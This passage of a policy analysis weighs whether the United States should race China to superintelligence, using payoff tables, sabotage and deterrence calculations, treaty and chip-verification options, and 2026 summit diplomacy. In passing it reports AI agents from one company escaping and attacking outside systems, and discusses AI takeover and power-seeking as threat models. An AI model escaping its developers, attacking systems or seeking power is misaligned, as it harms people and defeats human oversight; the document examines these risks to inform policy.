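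Victory might also be worth less than 1. In AI 2040's *Plan A*, the AI Futures Project recalls its earlier prediction that the race between companies would end in either extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. If a few people controlled the winning country's superintelligence, most of its citizens might not value the victory much. Halving the value of victory halves the limit on *C*, from 4 to 2. *Plan A* proposes to delay superintelligence until 2040, make all AI research public and let dozens of companies catch up with the leaders. This would deliberately give up the lead that Aschenbrenner wants to preserve and use for safety.

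The illustration includes only one government's interests, although a catastrophe would also kill people in countries that never joined the race. Cibralic (2026), in *The Strategist's Dilemma*, argues that leaders have special duties to their own citizens but also a duty to prevent grave harm to anyone. She thinks leaders should first rule out some strategies because of their catastrophic and irreversible risks, and weigh national advantage only among the rest. A rule like Compton's works this way, and would forbid a government to add ten percentage points of danger by joining a race, whatever it stood to win. But the 10 percent danger from the rival would remain, so the government would still need a way to reduce it.

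This illustration also assumes that the rival races no matter what the other country does. If holding back makes the rival more likely to hold back too, restraint has a benefit that the formula omits.

### Four tables for the same race

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum build their case against racing on this last point. They begin with the race as its supporters see it, then change the payoffs as they criticize the supporters' assumptions. The payoffs below are for one country, and the other country's are the same with the roles reversed. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum ask readers to focus mainly on the order of the numbers.

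| | Neither races | It races alone | Only the rival races | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First table | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Second table | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Third table | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Fourth table | 5 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

The first table is a prisoner's dilemma. A country gets 4 instead of 3 by racing if its rival holds back, and 2 instead of 0 if its rival races. Both therefore race and get 2 each, although each would get 3 if both held back.

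In the second table, the payoff when both race falls to 1, because Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think racing is more dangerous than its supporters admit. They describe five kinds of catastrophe, each killing at least 100 million people or doing comparable harm. AI with the wrong goals might take over, or someone might use obedient AI to seize power. A frightened rival might start a preventive war. A series of AI-caused disruptions might end in social collapse, or people might gradually hand power to AI systems even though each system did as it was told.

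Only the first of these is a failure to align AI with its developers' intentions. If all five were independent and each had a 5 percent chance of happening, the chance of at least one would be about 23 percent. Removing the first would lower it only to about 19 percent. Controllable AI might help people deal with the other four, but passing laws and calming a frightened rival take time. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that better AI could speed these up as much as it speeds up research.

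They also argue that racing undermines safety research. In a simple model they take from Joe Carlsmith, a developer is safe as long as its AI is no more capable than the most advanced AI it can handle safely. Much safety research consists of tests that can show when a developer is about to cross this line, but the results are of little use if competition prevents the developer from stopping. Racing also leaves researchers less time to study each generation of AI before the next one arrives.

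Supporters of racing can reply that safety researchers need advanced AI to study and to help with their work. If AI speeds up safety research as much as other AI research, half as much time is enough. Aschenbrenner hopes for something like this, but he worries that safety research will be harder to automate because its progress is harder to measure. Developers could compensate by giving safety a larger share of their computing power, but competition discourages this.

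In the third table, racing alone is worth 3 instead of 4, because the winner might not gain a decisive advantage. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suppose that AI improves through numbered levels. A country at level 30 might dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29. An intelligence explosion could open a wide gap, but it would also raise the chance that nobody controlled the leading AI, in which case no country would have the advantage.

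They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. It is no longer strictly dominant, because a country now gets 3 whether it races or not if its rival holds back. But if the rival races, racing still brings 1 instead of 0. Racing is therefore weakly dominant, meaning that it is never worse than holding back and sometimes better. A government that saw even a 1 percent chance of its rival racing would do better to race.

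In the fourth table, holding back together is worth 5, because cooperation would bring benefits of its own and reduce the risk of war. Each country now wants to hold back if the other does. If *k* is the probability that the rival holds back, restraint is worth 5*k* and racing is worth 3*k* + (1 − *k*), so restraint is better when *k* is above one third. The case for restraint depends on the value of cooperation. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that judging how likely governments are to cooperate is beyond the scope of their paper.

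They could have made a stronger case, because they note that human extinction may be much worse than domination by a rival but still rate a race between both countries above domination in their tables. If the payoff when both race is −1, restraint weakly dominates in the third table, without any extra benefit from cooperation. This corresponds to a *C* above the limit in the earlier illustration. The same change turns the second table into a game of chicken, in which each country wants to race if the other gives way and to give way if the other races. Leaders then have a reason to look reckless, which could lead to a race that neither wants.

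RAND's game models of the contest between the United States and China mostly favor competition, but adding existential risks that build up over time could create conditions for cooperation. For example, if each year of racing carried a 5 percent chance of catastrophe, the chance of one within ten years would be about 40 percent.

### A rival that might not race

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on whether a country should race against a rival that is certain to race. They think no government is certain to, and that when one country races, others become more likely to join because they begin to fear domination. They cite China's government as one that doesn't seem to be racing. They also argued in 2025 that a true race had not yet begun, because governments were investing little in the most advanced AI, researchers moved between countries, and developers were publishing many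 of the leading models. Part of this evidence was out of date by late 2026, when the American president had publicly committed to winning, but there were still few signs of a crash program in China.

The result of the illustration changes considerably if the rival might hold back. Suppose that if one country holds back, there is an even chance that the other does too, and that a standoff in which nobody builds superintelligence is worth 1/2, halfway between domination and victory. With *p* at 20 percent and *q* at 10 percent, restraint is worth 0.25 − 0.05*C*. Racing makes the rival race too, so it is still worth 0.4 − 0.2*C*. Restraint is then better whenever *C* is above 1, whereas *C* had to be above 4 when the rival was certain to race.

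Supporters of racing would dispute the even chance. If China would race whatever the United States did, the United States would gain nothing from this effect by holding back. A government that can't rely on its rival to hold back could still try to stop it by force.

### How reliable sabotage would have to be

The payoffs in the third table change if a country that holds back can sabotage a rival that races alone. The sabotage succeeds with probability *s*, and success puts both countries where they would be if neither had raced, which is worth 3. When the rival races, holding back is therefore worth 3*s* and racing is worth 1, so holding back is better if *s* is above one third. When the rival holds back, the country gets 3 whether or not it races, so it loses nothing by holding back too.

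Sabotage can also lead to wider conflict. If every attempt costs both countries *e*, holding back against a racer is worth 3*s* − *e*, and restraint pays only if

*s* > (1 + *e*)/3.

If the escalation cost is 1, sabotage must succeed two times in three for restraint to be better than racing. If the cost is 2 or more, restraint is no better than racing even if sabotage always succeeds.

Some escalation cost can help deter racing, however, because it gives a racer something to lose. In the second table, racing alone is worth 4. Without an escalation cost, a country that raced alone and faced sabotage could expect 4 − *s*. Unless sabotage always worked, that is more than the 3 it would get by holding back. The cost must be greater than 1 − *s* to remove this advantage. It must also be less than 3*s* − 1, or the country that held back would do better to race. If sabotage works 60 percent of the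 time, the cost has to lie between 0.4 and 0.8. If it works less than half the time, no cost meets both conditions.

The required success rate also depends on how bad catastrophe would be. Take *p* as 20 percent and *q* as 10 again, and assume that the rival is racing. Successful sabotage produces a standoff worth 1/2, and failed sabotage leaves the rival's project as dangerous as before. Restraint pays if

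*s* > [(1 − *p*)/2 − (*p* − *q*)*C* + *e*] / (1/2 + *qC*).

| How bad catastrophe is (*C*) | Success rate needed with no escalation cost | Success rate needed with an escalation cost of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no worse than domination) | 80% | 100% |
| 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 2 | 29% | 43% |
| 3 | 13% | 25% |

A government that fears a rival's victory as much as catastrophe needs sabotage that almost always works to justify holding back. One that thinks catastrophe is much worse can accept sabotage that usually fails, because even a modest chance of stopping the rival is better than adding to the danger by racing. The required success rate also falls as racing becomes more dangerous. With *p* at 50 percent and no harm from escalation, a government in the first row needs only a 50 percent success rate, and in the other rows it should hold back even without sabotage. This helps explain why Hendrycks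 and colleagues accept imperfect deterrence, whereas it would appeal much less to someone who shares Aschenbrenner's priorities.

These figures assume that a government would carry out its threat, which critics of MAIM doubt. They also assume that sabotage either stops a rival's project for good or fails completely. If sabotage only delays the project, its value depends on what people do with the extra time.

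Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say a standoff could raise or lower the risk of losing control. It would give researchers more time to improve their methods. But governments might train AI systems to police and defeat their rivals, and systems trained for conflict could be more inclined to seek power. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum don't know which effect would be larger, and they note that governments would train AI to favor their own side anyway.

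### Keeping options open

Since nobody knows *p*, *q* or *s*, a government might prefer not to commit itself yet. RAND recommends this in a strategy called "Freedom of Action". Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*, describes its aim as securing American advantage while making sure that humanity survives and keeps its agency. The strategy has four parts:

- invest in AI safety, in tools that preserve human agency, and in sharing AI's benefits;
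- build ways to see what the most advanced AI can do at home and abroad, and to verify possible agreements;
- reform the national security agencies for a world with advanced AI;
- help citizens, companies and officials understand AI, and prepare emergency plans.

RAND compares seven strategies. "Dominance", in which the United States leads and suppresses other countries' AI, resembles Aschenbrenner's proposal. "Deterrence" is harsher than MAIM in that the United States would destroy foreign projects if necessary, but more restrained in that it would halt its own development above set limits without waiting for a rival to force it. Four others are joint development with other countries, including China, informal coordination to prepare for accidents, a verified global moratorium, and acceleration through market competition. The last is to build scattered, self-sustaining settlements where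 some people might survive if everything else fails.

The choice among these depends on five questions:

| Question | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|
| Is dangerous AI close? | Buy time and build defenses | Faster development becomes more attractive |
| Can people and advanced AI coexist in a stable way? | Building it becomes more attractive | Restrain or suppress it, or protect people by other means |
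| Can countries cooperate on restraint? | Cooperative strategies become possible | Restraint requires coercion |
| Can one country gain a decisive advantage? | Acting alone may make sense if the United States could keep that advantage | No country can use AI to dictate terms to the world |
| Can governments suppress AI programs? | Deterrence becomes possible | Others can continue dangerous work without fear of being stopped |

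We can use the earlier numbers to see why waiting for better answers can be worthwhile. Suppose *C* is 2, *q* is 10 percent, and *p* is equally likely to be 20 or 50 percent. A government that had to choose now would hold back, because holding back is worth −0.2 on average and racing about −0.38. If it could first learn *p*, it would race at 20 percent, for an average of 0, and hold back at 50 percent, for −0.2. Its average result would then be −0.1, an improvement of 0.1. The information is therefore worth a tenth of the difference between being dominated and winning, which would justify a great deal of spending on safety research and intelligence.

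But waiting can also weaken the country's position. If the government's chance of winning fell from a half to a quarter while it studied the question, racing at a 20 percent risk of losing control would be worth −0.2, the same as holding back, and the information would be worth nothing. Freedom of Action is most useful if safety research produces answers faster than the country loses its position. The United States has some room to wait because of its advantage in computing power, although nobody knows how long useful answers would take.

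Some preparations also close off other choices. Safety and verification research and better knowledge of what AI can do would help under most of RAND's strategies. Hardening datacenters against attack would help a country that later decided to race, but it would undermine MAIM. Frelinger and Mueller's resilience plan, which also aims to preserve long-term options, includes defenses against rivals' AI-enabled weapons. If China saw such measures as preparations for a bid for dominance, the United States might keep its own options open but make China less willing to show restraint.

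Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, thinks the plan mainly implies that the United States would have to spend a lot of money. In September 2026 he judged that American policy came closest to RAND's acceleration strategy. He compared it to spending everything on a car's engine and nothing on its brakes or headlights.

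## Treaties, verification and bargaining with China

If China agreed to slow down too, the United States could wait for better answers about how to control AI without falling behind. Aschenbrenner and his critics all want an agreement with China eventually, but they disagree about when China would have a reason to sign one and keep it.

### Why Aschenbrenner would bargain last

In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner argues against an early treaty partly because he distrusts Beijing and partly because both governments would be tempted to cheat. He argues that they would limit superintelligence only if both took its dangers seriously, and that by then both would also see its military value. Each would fear that a country a few months behind might stay behind forever, so each would be tempted to cheat and would suspect the other of cheating. He adds that treaties have gone badly even on climate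 change, which he considers a much easier problem.

He compares two kinds of arms control. In the 1980s the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to large cuts in their nuclear forces but kept thousands of weapons each. Suppose each side has 5,000 warheads and one secretly builds 500 more. The cheater has 10 percent more than its rival, which can still destroy it. If both had given up all their warheads, the same 500 would be a monopoly. Aschenbrenner therefore considers arms control stable at high numbers and unstable near zero. He thinks it is also unstable when technology is changing fast, and cites the Washington Naval Treaty as a case where limits on weapons made things worse. (Barnett and Scher use the same treaty as a model for scrapping datacenters.)

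In his view, an AI treaty would resemble complete nuclear disarmament because, if a lead of months is decisive, a small secret project could overpower every country that complied.

The comparison with nuclear disarmament is only partly right, because a country that pauses AI development keeps its chips, its engineers and its latest model, and can resume faster than a disarmed country could build a new warhead. If the United States caught China cheating after three months, American laboratories could restart the next day with, by Parrack's estimate, about nine times China's computing power. China would keep its three-month head start, but that would matter a great deal only if three months could decide the contest. So the objection to treaties, like the argument for racing, depends on the belief that a short lead can be decisive. The objection is also stronger against a treaty that requires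 countries to destroy chips than against one that leaves the chips idle.

Aschenbrenner would make a deal with China once the United States was clearly winning. He would worry less about cheating then, because a country with superintelligence could probably find a secret project and stop it. But China would be signing away any chance of catching up. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026), Salib and Simon Goldstein argue that China won't accept a deal that puts it permanently in second place. They want the United States to threaten to throttle China's progress while the race is still undecided, to get an agreement that slows both countries and that China might have a reason to keep.

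### How his critics would start sooner

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang share Aschenbrenner's distrust of a voluntary moratorium that nobody can verify, but they count on the threat of sabotage to make governments accept inspections. They would begin with more modest cooperation that doesn't require either country to restrain itself. They write that "all nations have an interest in limiting the AI capabilities of terrorists", and propose building on existing controls over fissile material and the ingredients of chemical weapons.

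Breakout is a smaller problem here. China would gain little by secretly helping a terrorist group get an AI system that can design viruses, because the virus might spread to China. Nuclear powers have also cooperated this way before. Even while they pointed missiles at each other, the United States and the Soviet Union both backed the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which aimed to keep other countries from getting nuclear weapons.

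But the Soviet arsenal kept growing for almost two decades after 1968. Governments can work together against smaller threats for years without slowing their own race, so success against terrorists would be little evidence of whether they could agree on superintelligence. China would also have to give up more than it seems. Anyone can download many of the best Chinese models, and keeping dangerous models from terrorists would eventually mean telling Chinese companies to stop publishing some of them.

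Both sides in this debate rely on pressure rather than goodwill to produce an agreement. In Aschenbrenner's plan, China signs because it has lost the race, and the agreement holds as long as the United States keeps its superiority. His critics want both countries to sign while each can still wreck the other's project, and their agreement holds as long as both remain vulnerable. A two-year American lead would help Aschenbrenner's plan but might ruin his critics', because China might no longer be able to tell what it needed to sabotage or reach it in time.

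### Amodei's coalition and his slowdown

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, fears many of the same catastrophes and is building the technology that might cause them. In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he proposed a coalition of democracies that would develop powerful AI quickly and keep advanced chips from its adversaries. The coalition would use AI to gain military superiority and offer a share of AI's benefits to countries that supported it. As more countries joined, even its adversaries would eventually do better to accept the offer than to compete. Aschenbrenner had described a very similar deal four months earlier.

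SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that in January 2026 Amodei thought China was several years behind in making frontier chips in quantity. He expected the critical period of AI development to fall within those years, and saw "no reason to give a giant boost" to China's AI industry during it. If a country needs to deny chips only for those few years, it can hope to lift the controls later, although Amodei did not promise that.

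He became more worried about speed over the following months. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, from June, compared political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a full day to say hello. His September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, set out three steps:

1. AI companies give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, so that someone independent can check their promises.
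2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to how fast AI may improve, with help from their governments where the law makes this difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously the difficulty of checking that they comply.

Amodei wrote that these steps "do not need to be taken strictly in order", so talks with China need not wait until the United States has won. This is the main difference from Aschenbrenner's timetable. He said he hadn't supported earlier calls to slow down because the models of 2023 were too weak to act in the world or deceive anyone. Studying them to learn about dangerous AI would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By 2026 the models had become worth studying, and he thought an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously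 wrong.

Amodei would let the democracies slow down only by the length of their lead, which was a few months. To gain that year, the United States would have to either widen its lead first, perhaps through tighter chip controls, or persuade China to slow down too. So Amodei's plan may not provide enough time without coordination with China, which he lists last and expects to be the hardest step.

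In the passage on China that Bauschard quotes, Amodei warns that Chinese projects would run "the alignment risks that US companies are carefully preventing". He thinks that even if they avoided those risks, they could dominate the democracies militarily. Bauschard finds this contradictory, because Amodei warns that AI might escape its makers but imagines Chinese AI systems as obedient weapons of the state. The claim that US companies are carefully preventing these risks is also doubtful, because Amodei's essay was prompted by an attack from OpenAI's agents and reports less severe incidents across the industry, including at Anthropic. Chinese developers might well take fewer precautions, but the essay's evidence of AI out of control comes mostly from the United States.

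*Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called Amodei's essay proof that the United States was seeking "technological hegemony in AI". The *Global Times*, a state newspaper, quoted three Chinese researchers who argued that Amodei wanted cooperation and containment at the same time. One of them, Xiang Ligang, said that Amodei accepts that slowing AI would eventually require China's help, yet advocates restricting chips, computing power and models to hold China back.

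Xiang has found a real tension in the plan. Chip controls reduce the damage China could do by breaking an agreement, but relaxing them is also among the most valuable things the United States could offer in return for one. A negotiator who rules that out must find something else that China wants. Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* raises a different objection, that a danger on the scale Amodei describes doesn't stop at a coalition's borders. It proposes a United Nations process on verification and would give the power to restrict the most dangerous systems to a body that represents more than one bloc.

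In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) still wanted coordination with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls". He called a pause infeasible and undesirable, though he wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Anthropic had likewise argued that the United States is most likely to engage China successfully on safety if it keeps its advantage in computing power. Amodei and Anthropic therefore agree with Aschenbrenner that the democracies should bargain from a stronger position.

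The November essay also proposes American legislation with "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement". Hendrycks and Khoja want governments to treat much the same activity as a red line, and to respond with sabotage if it is crossed. An American law against it would give Chinese leaders some of the reassurance that MAIM is meant to provide through threats, if they could verify that American companies were obeying it.

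### MIRI's proposed halt

MIRI and Amodei reach opposite conclusions about pausing. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would stop countries from developing superintelligence until they had found ways to deal with its dangers, "potentially decades" later. The members would limit the size of training runs and forbid research that brings superintelligence closer. People could keep using safe, existing AI systems.

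The ban on research is the most intrusive part of the proposal, but limits on training would not last long without it. Suppose a laboratory would need three months and all its chips to train a dangerous model. A secret site with a hundredth as many chips would need 25 years. If training efficiency kept tripling every year, then four years later the same site could train that model in less than four months. An agreement that limited chips but not research would therefore have to keep lowering its limits, until inspectors were looking for clusters small enough to hide in an ordinary office building.

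The proposal acknowledges several drawbacks. Countries would give up beneficial AI, and the United States would give up its lead. Inspections might leak secrets, and industry and financial markets would suffer. The proposal also acknowledges that the agreement creates some new openings for authoritarian power, but argues that the present course creates more. A government that can forbid a line of research for decades needs powers to find out who is doing it, and it could use them against other people too.

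The United States and China would do most of the checking with their existing intelligence agencies, and an international body would help them coordinate. This arrangement is easier to start than the United Nations system the Toda Peace Institute wants, since two governments can agree faster than nearly two hundred. But smaller countries would have to trust the United States and China, which would gain the most if they ended the halt together.

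Aschenbrenner's breakout objection applies to this agreement more than to any other, because the agreement sets the permitted level low and keeps it there. MIRI answers partly with verification and partly by arguing that a country that secretly raced ahead would also lose, because an uncontrolled superintelligence would kill everyone, including its makers. But a government that trusted its engineers to control the system might still try.

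Such a halt would bind both countries from the start. Astral Codex Ten points out that most people who want to pause AI want a mutual pause. It quotes Pause AI, one of the more radical campaign groups, which asks for an international pause "enforced by a treaty" that China would also have to sign. The common objection that China would overtake the United States during a pause therefore does not address what most of these campaigners propose, although it is fair to ask what happens if China refuses.

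*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* concedes that nobody will adopt its proposal soon, and describes stages that could lead up to it. The early stages might look much like Amodei's third step. The two positions diverge later, because Amodei thinks a year or two, used well, would do a great deal of good, while MIRI is prepared to wait for decades.

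### What inspectors could check

Verification means checking that another party is keeping an agreement. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* notes that technical verification methods made nuclear agreements possible between governments that didn't trust each other. Whether such methods could make an AI agreement possible depends on what the agreement forbids.

| Rule | How to check it | Could governments do this in late 2026? |
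|---|---|---|
| No datacenter above a set size | Satellite images, electricity use | Yes, for the largest sites |
| All advanced chips at declared sites | Sales records, visits to count chips | Partly, since smuggling and old sales leave gaps |
| No training run above a set size | Records that chips keep of their own work | Not until both sides trust the chips and the records |
| No AI research without human direction | Evaluators inside laboratories | At companies that admit them, but hardly across borders |
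| No research on better algorithms | Interviews, informants, spying | Poorly, since a few people can do some of it on little equipment |
| Deletion of a dangerous model | Witnesses | No, since a hidden copy could survive |

The third rule shows how much new technology could help. A chip could regularly save a record of the numbers in its memory. The owner would declare what the chip had been doing, and an inspector would repeat a small part of that work to see whether the results matched the record. Suppose a country has a million chips at declared sites and secretly uses 10,000 of them for forbidden training. An inspector who checks 500 chips at random has a better than 99 percent chance of finding at least one of the 10,000. Because inspectors would need to check only a sample, the owner could keep most of its work private.

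But if the 10,000 chips are in a building the inspectors don't know about, the inspectors could check every declared chip and find nothing wrong. Nuclear inspectors face the same problem, but uranium enrichment requires unusual equipment, whereas a small AI datacenter looks like any other datacenter. Governments would need good records of every advanced chip from the factory onward. China makes some of its own chips, so American inspectors would have to rely on records from Chinese factories for part of the count.

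Amodei's first step, placing evaluators inside laboratories, would help with rules that nobody can check from outside. Evaluators can see whether people are still directing the research and whether a company has ignored a warning. Amodei takes the idea from banking, where regulators sometimes place supervisors among a bank's employees. But an American evaluator at Anthropic would reassure the American public more than the Chinese government, and neither government is likely to let the other's citizens work in its best laboratories. Hendrycks has suggested using AI inspectors that report only whether a project complies, which might eventually solve this problem.

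Aschenbrenner's argument is strong against a halt that includes research but weaker against a limit on giant datacenters, because in late 2026 the largest training projects still needed sites that satellites could find. Cheating would still be possible under an agreement that covered only those sites, but a cheater would have to work more slowly and with fewer chips.

Better verification methods will help only if they are ready when governments need them. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to back international efforts to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The Center for American Progress says OpenAI and Anthropic later endorsed the letter, which did not define how such pacing would work. IFP, a Washington think tank, suggests that the US government use its talks with China to write joint guidelines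 for rapid AI progress and to prepare verification measures. Both countries could decide later whether to use them.

*The scramble*, an essay on a forum for effective altruists, explains why this preparation might matter. It expects a president to make quick decisions in an emergency, using whatever tools and plans already exist, with no "multiyear process" to create an agency that understands AI. A government that had already tested a way to count chips could offer China an inspection that week, instead of only a promise, which is the kind of agreement that everyone in this debate distrusts.

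### Is China racing to superintelligence?

Aschenbrenner advised the United States to assume that China would make an all-out effort. If China isn't making one, an imminent Chinese breakout is less likely, and an agreement would require China to give up less.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at the University of Cambridge, argued in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) that there was little evidence of a Chinese government drive to reach superintelligence first, and that American talk of a race was dangerous because it could help to start one. According to The Wire China, American companies warned that America would lose to China unless the government helped them build power plants, removed state regulations and gave them access to copyrighted material. The companies stood to gain from this claim, which is a reason to want better evidence than their word, though it doesn't make the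 claim false.

A March 2026 Brookings analysis describes Chinese developers as competing to make AI cheaper to run, get more people to use it and build it into machines such as robots. Its writer, Chan (2026), told a congressional committee in April that the goal of Chinese policymakers "is not to achieve AGI". The Union of Concerned Scientists' *China and the United States Are Racing Towards Different Ends in AI* also says that the two countries have different aims, and that Chinese leaders are open to the idea that sharing what they learn may serve China's interests.

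This is good evidence about official policy up to the spring of 2026, but China's companies may not share the government's priorities. Zhang (2026) translates a blog post by Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek, in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*. Liu expected AI to match his own specialized programming within a year. He kept working because he believed other companies would build such systems anyway, leaving him "no choice but to join the cruel arms race". He also wrote that he especially didn't want Anthropic to control the most advanced AI. Liu is only one engineer, but his reasoning is similar to Aschenbrenner's in advising the United States.

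Some Chinese executives had begun to talk about AI that improves itself. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that the developer Zhipu wanted its next model to be "fully self-training" and that Tencent's chief AI scientist called recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". It seemed to the author that Chinese AI companies had started to take AGI seriously, but not superintelligence.

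American experience suggests that this matters more than the government's stated goals. The United States had no government crash program when AI began to speed up its own development in 2026. Private companies reached that point on their own, and Chinese companies might do the same if they had enough chips. Chan's testimony is therefore strong evidence against a state-run Chinese dash for superintelligence, but much weaker evidence against the possibility that China will reach the same point a few months after the United States.

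The evidence also has a mixed effect on the prospects for a treaty. A government that doesn't expect superintelligence gives up little by promising not to build it, but it also has little reason to let foreign inspectors into its datacenters or pay for an elaborate system to stop something it considers remote. If Chinese leaders became more alarmed, they might accept more inspection, but they might also start the race that Aschenbrenner predicted.

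### The talks of 2026

President Trump and President Xi Jinping met three times in 2026. After their Washington summit in September, the two governments agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The name is misleading, because the White House said the leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). Days later, Trump ordered federal agencies to make the same change in their documents and gave regulators 60 days to define the term (ChinaTechNews, *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'*, 2026).

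The Trump-Xi summit produced no binding limits on AI. *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (Mills, 2026) reports that US trade representative Jamieson Greer said there were "no specific new AI developments". Trump intended to leave regulation of advanced AI unchanged, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control. They also agreed to discuss a way to notify each other of AI incidents. Amodei's November essay praised the White House for steps to establish an incident hotline, which sounds further along than an agreement to discuss one.

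Even a hotline would help reduce a danger that both strategies create. Suppose an American company's agents escaped and attacked Chinese computers, as OpenAI's agents attacked outside systems in the summer. Without a warning, Chinese officials might mistake this for an attack by the US government. A call from Washington would give them another explanation, though they might not believe it.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they discussed superintelligence without defining it. They also covered about $60 billion in tariff reductions, Chinese purchases of American farm products and an extension of their trade truce. The next day Trump told reporters that they had agreed to "do some joint guardrails" for AI. His Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders agreed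 that people should stay involved in military decisions. China's short official record of the meeting added little.

The promise about military decisions builds on a November 2024 agreement between Xi and President Biden that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The new promise covers more decisions, but Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted at the end of November that neither side had explained how it would work. The promise also doesn't cover AI research, so a country could keep generals in charge of every weapon and still let AI systems design their own successors.

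Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) describes a sharper disagreement at the time of the meeting, with Trump resisting limits. Aschenbrenner had expected China to be the obstacle to caution. However, Xi risked little by taking his position, because a country that is behind usually gains from rules that slow the leader, and calling for safety doesn't commit anyone to inspections.

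More surprisingly, an article in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's journal of theory, warned four days before Trump's remark about guardrails that AI could threaten human survival. It said that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with what people expect. According to jacquesthibs, the analyst Matt Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. The article did not call for slowing down, and some readers may take it as the journal's own opinion. But official outlets rarely print such warnings by accident, and the article shows that at least part of the Party's establishment had encountered the idea that worries all the authors in this debate.

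These events support Aschenbrenner's forecast better than his explanation. He said an early safety treaty was very unlikely, and there was none by early December. The new American rule on foreign datacenters took effect on the day the leaders met in Shenzhen. But he argued that a treaty would fail because both governments would understand superintelligence well enough to fear losing the race. In 2026 the American president didn't want more regulation, and the Chinese government showed few signs of expecting a decisive advantage. The talks also began when the American lead was only a few months, long before the clear victory he wanted to wait for.

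Hendrycks and his co-authors can point to the hotline and the shared concern about keeping people in control, which resemble their proposals for avoiding escalation. But the central part of their theory is missing, because neither government publicly threatened to sabotage the other's AI projects, and neither offered to let the other inspect them. The agenda in Shenzhen suggests that ordinary trade was giving the leaders a reason to meet. Salib and Goldstein would tie that kind of economic pressure to AI, which neither leader had done in public.

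Amodei's third step comes closest to what happened, since the United States talked to China about safety while tightening its chip controls. China's commerce ministry had attacked that combination in September, but less than two weeks later the Chinese government agreed to the dialogue. China was evidently willing to talk despite the tighter controls. It had not yet had to decide whether to slow down despite them, because Trump hadn't asked it to.

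## The authors' interests and later conduct

All four authors had worked for, advised or invested in companies that build AI. The strategies they recommend could affect those companies, and in some cases their own wealth, so readers have reason to ask whether these interests partly explain their disagreement.

### Aschenbrenner's fund

Aschenbrenner first worked at the FTX Future Fund, a charity that collapsed in November 2022 along with the cryptocurrency exchange that funded it. He joined OpenAI's Superalignment team in 2023. Goldman (2025) reports in a *Fortune* profile that Aschenbrenner wrote a memo there calling the company's protection against foreign theft "egregiously insufficient". He believes the memo was the real reason OpenAI fired him, which the company denies. He was pressing for tighter security before he had a fund of his own to promote.

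The fund, which has the same name as the essays, bought shares in chip, infrastructure and power companies. A spokesperson told Goldman that Aschenbrenner had put almost all his net worth into it. The fund gained 47 percent after fees in the first half of 2025. *Why Leopold Aschenbrenner's AI hedge fund is betting big on power companies* (Goldman, 2026) reports that by March 2026 it was betting heavily on power companies and Bitcoin miners.

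Some people in AI safety thought Aschenbrenner had sold out. One former OpenAI researcher said he either no longer considered the risk to humanity a big deal or was "arguably being disingenuous". Sholto Douglas, a friend who works at Anthropic, told Goldman that the fund was a "theory of change", because Aschenbrenner would have more credibility in finance if he backed his forecasts with his own money.

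The investments are good evidence that he believed AI would grow quickly. We can infer less from them about his advice on China, since someone could buy the same shares while campaigning for a treaty. But he also predicted that the government would spend trillions of dollars on chips and power, and his fund owned shares in companies that sell them.

The fund nearly failed in July 2026. Roytburg (2026), in *The power couple of AI is getting married in Carmel*, reports that it had grown to $45 billion and borrowed three to four dollars for every dollar of its own. A later trade report puts the fund's size before the crisis at more than $20 billion. When some of its main holdings fell 30 percent, banks demanded more collateral, and rival traders who had worked out what it owned bet that it would have to sell. The investment firm Citadel bought most of its public holdings at a discount. The fund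 lost 67 percent that month but was still up 80 percent for the year.

In August the Securities and Exchange Commission sent major banks subpoenas about the fund, according to Parmar, Doherty and White (2026) in *SEC subpoenas Wall Street banks over Situational Awareness*. A subpoena is a demand for information and does not establish that anyone broke the law.

The borrowing created a sharper conflict of interest than the shares did. A fund that borrows three dollars for every dollar of its own holds four dollars of shares, so a 25 percent fall wipes out its investors' money. In his essays, Aschenbrenner recommends being ready to pause AI development for six months, and announcing such a pause could easily have caused a fall that large. Until July he therefore had a strong financial reason to dislike a measure his strategy depends on, whether or not this influenced him.

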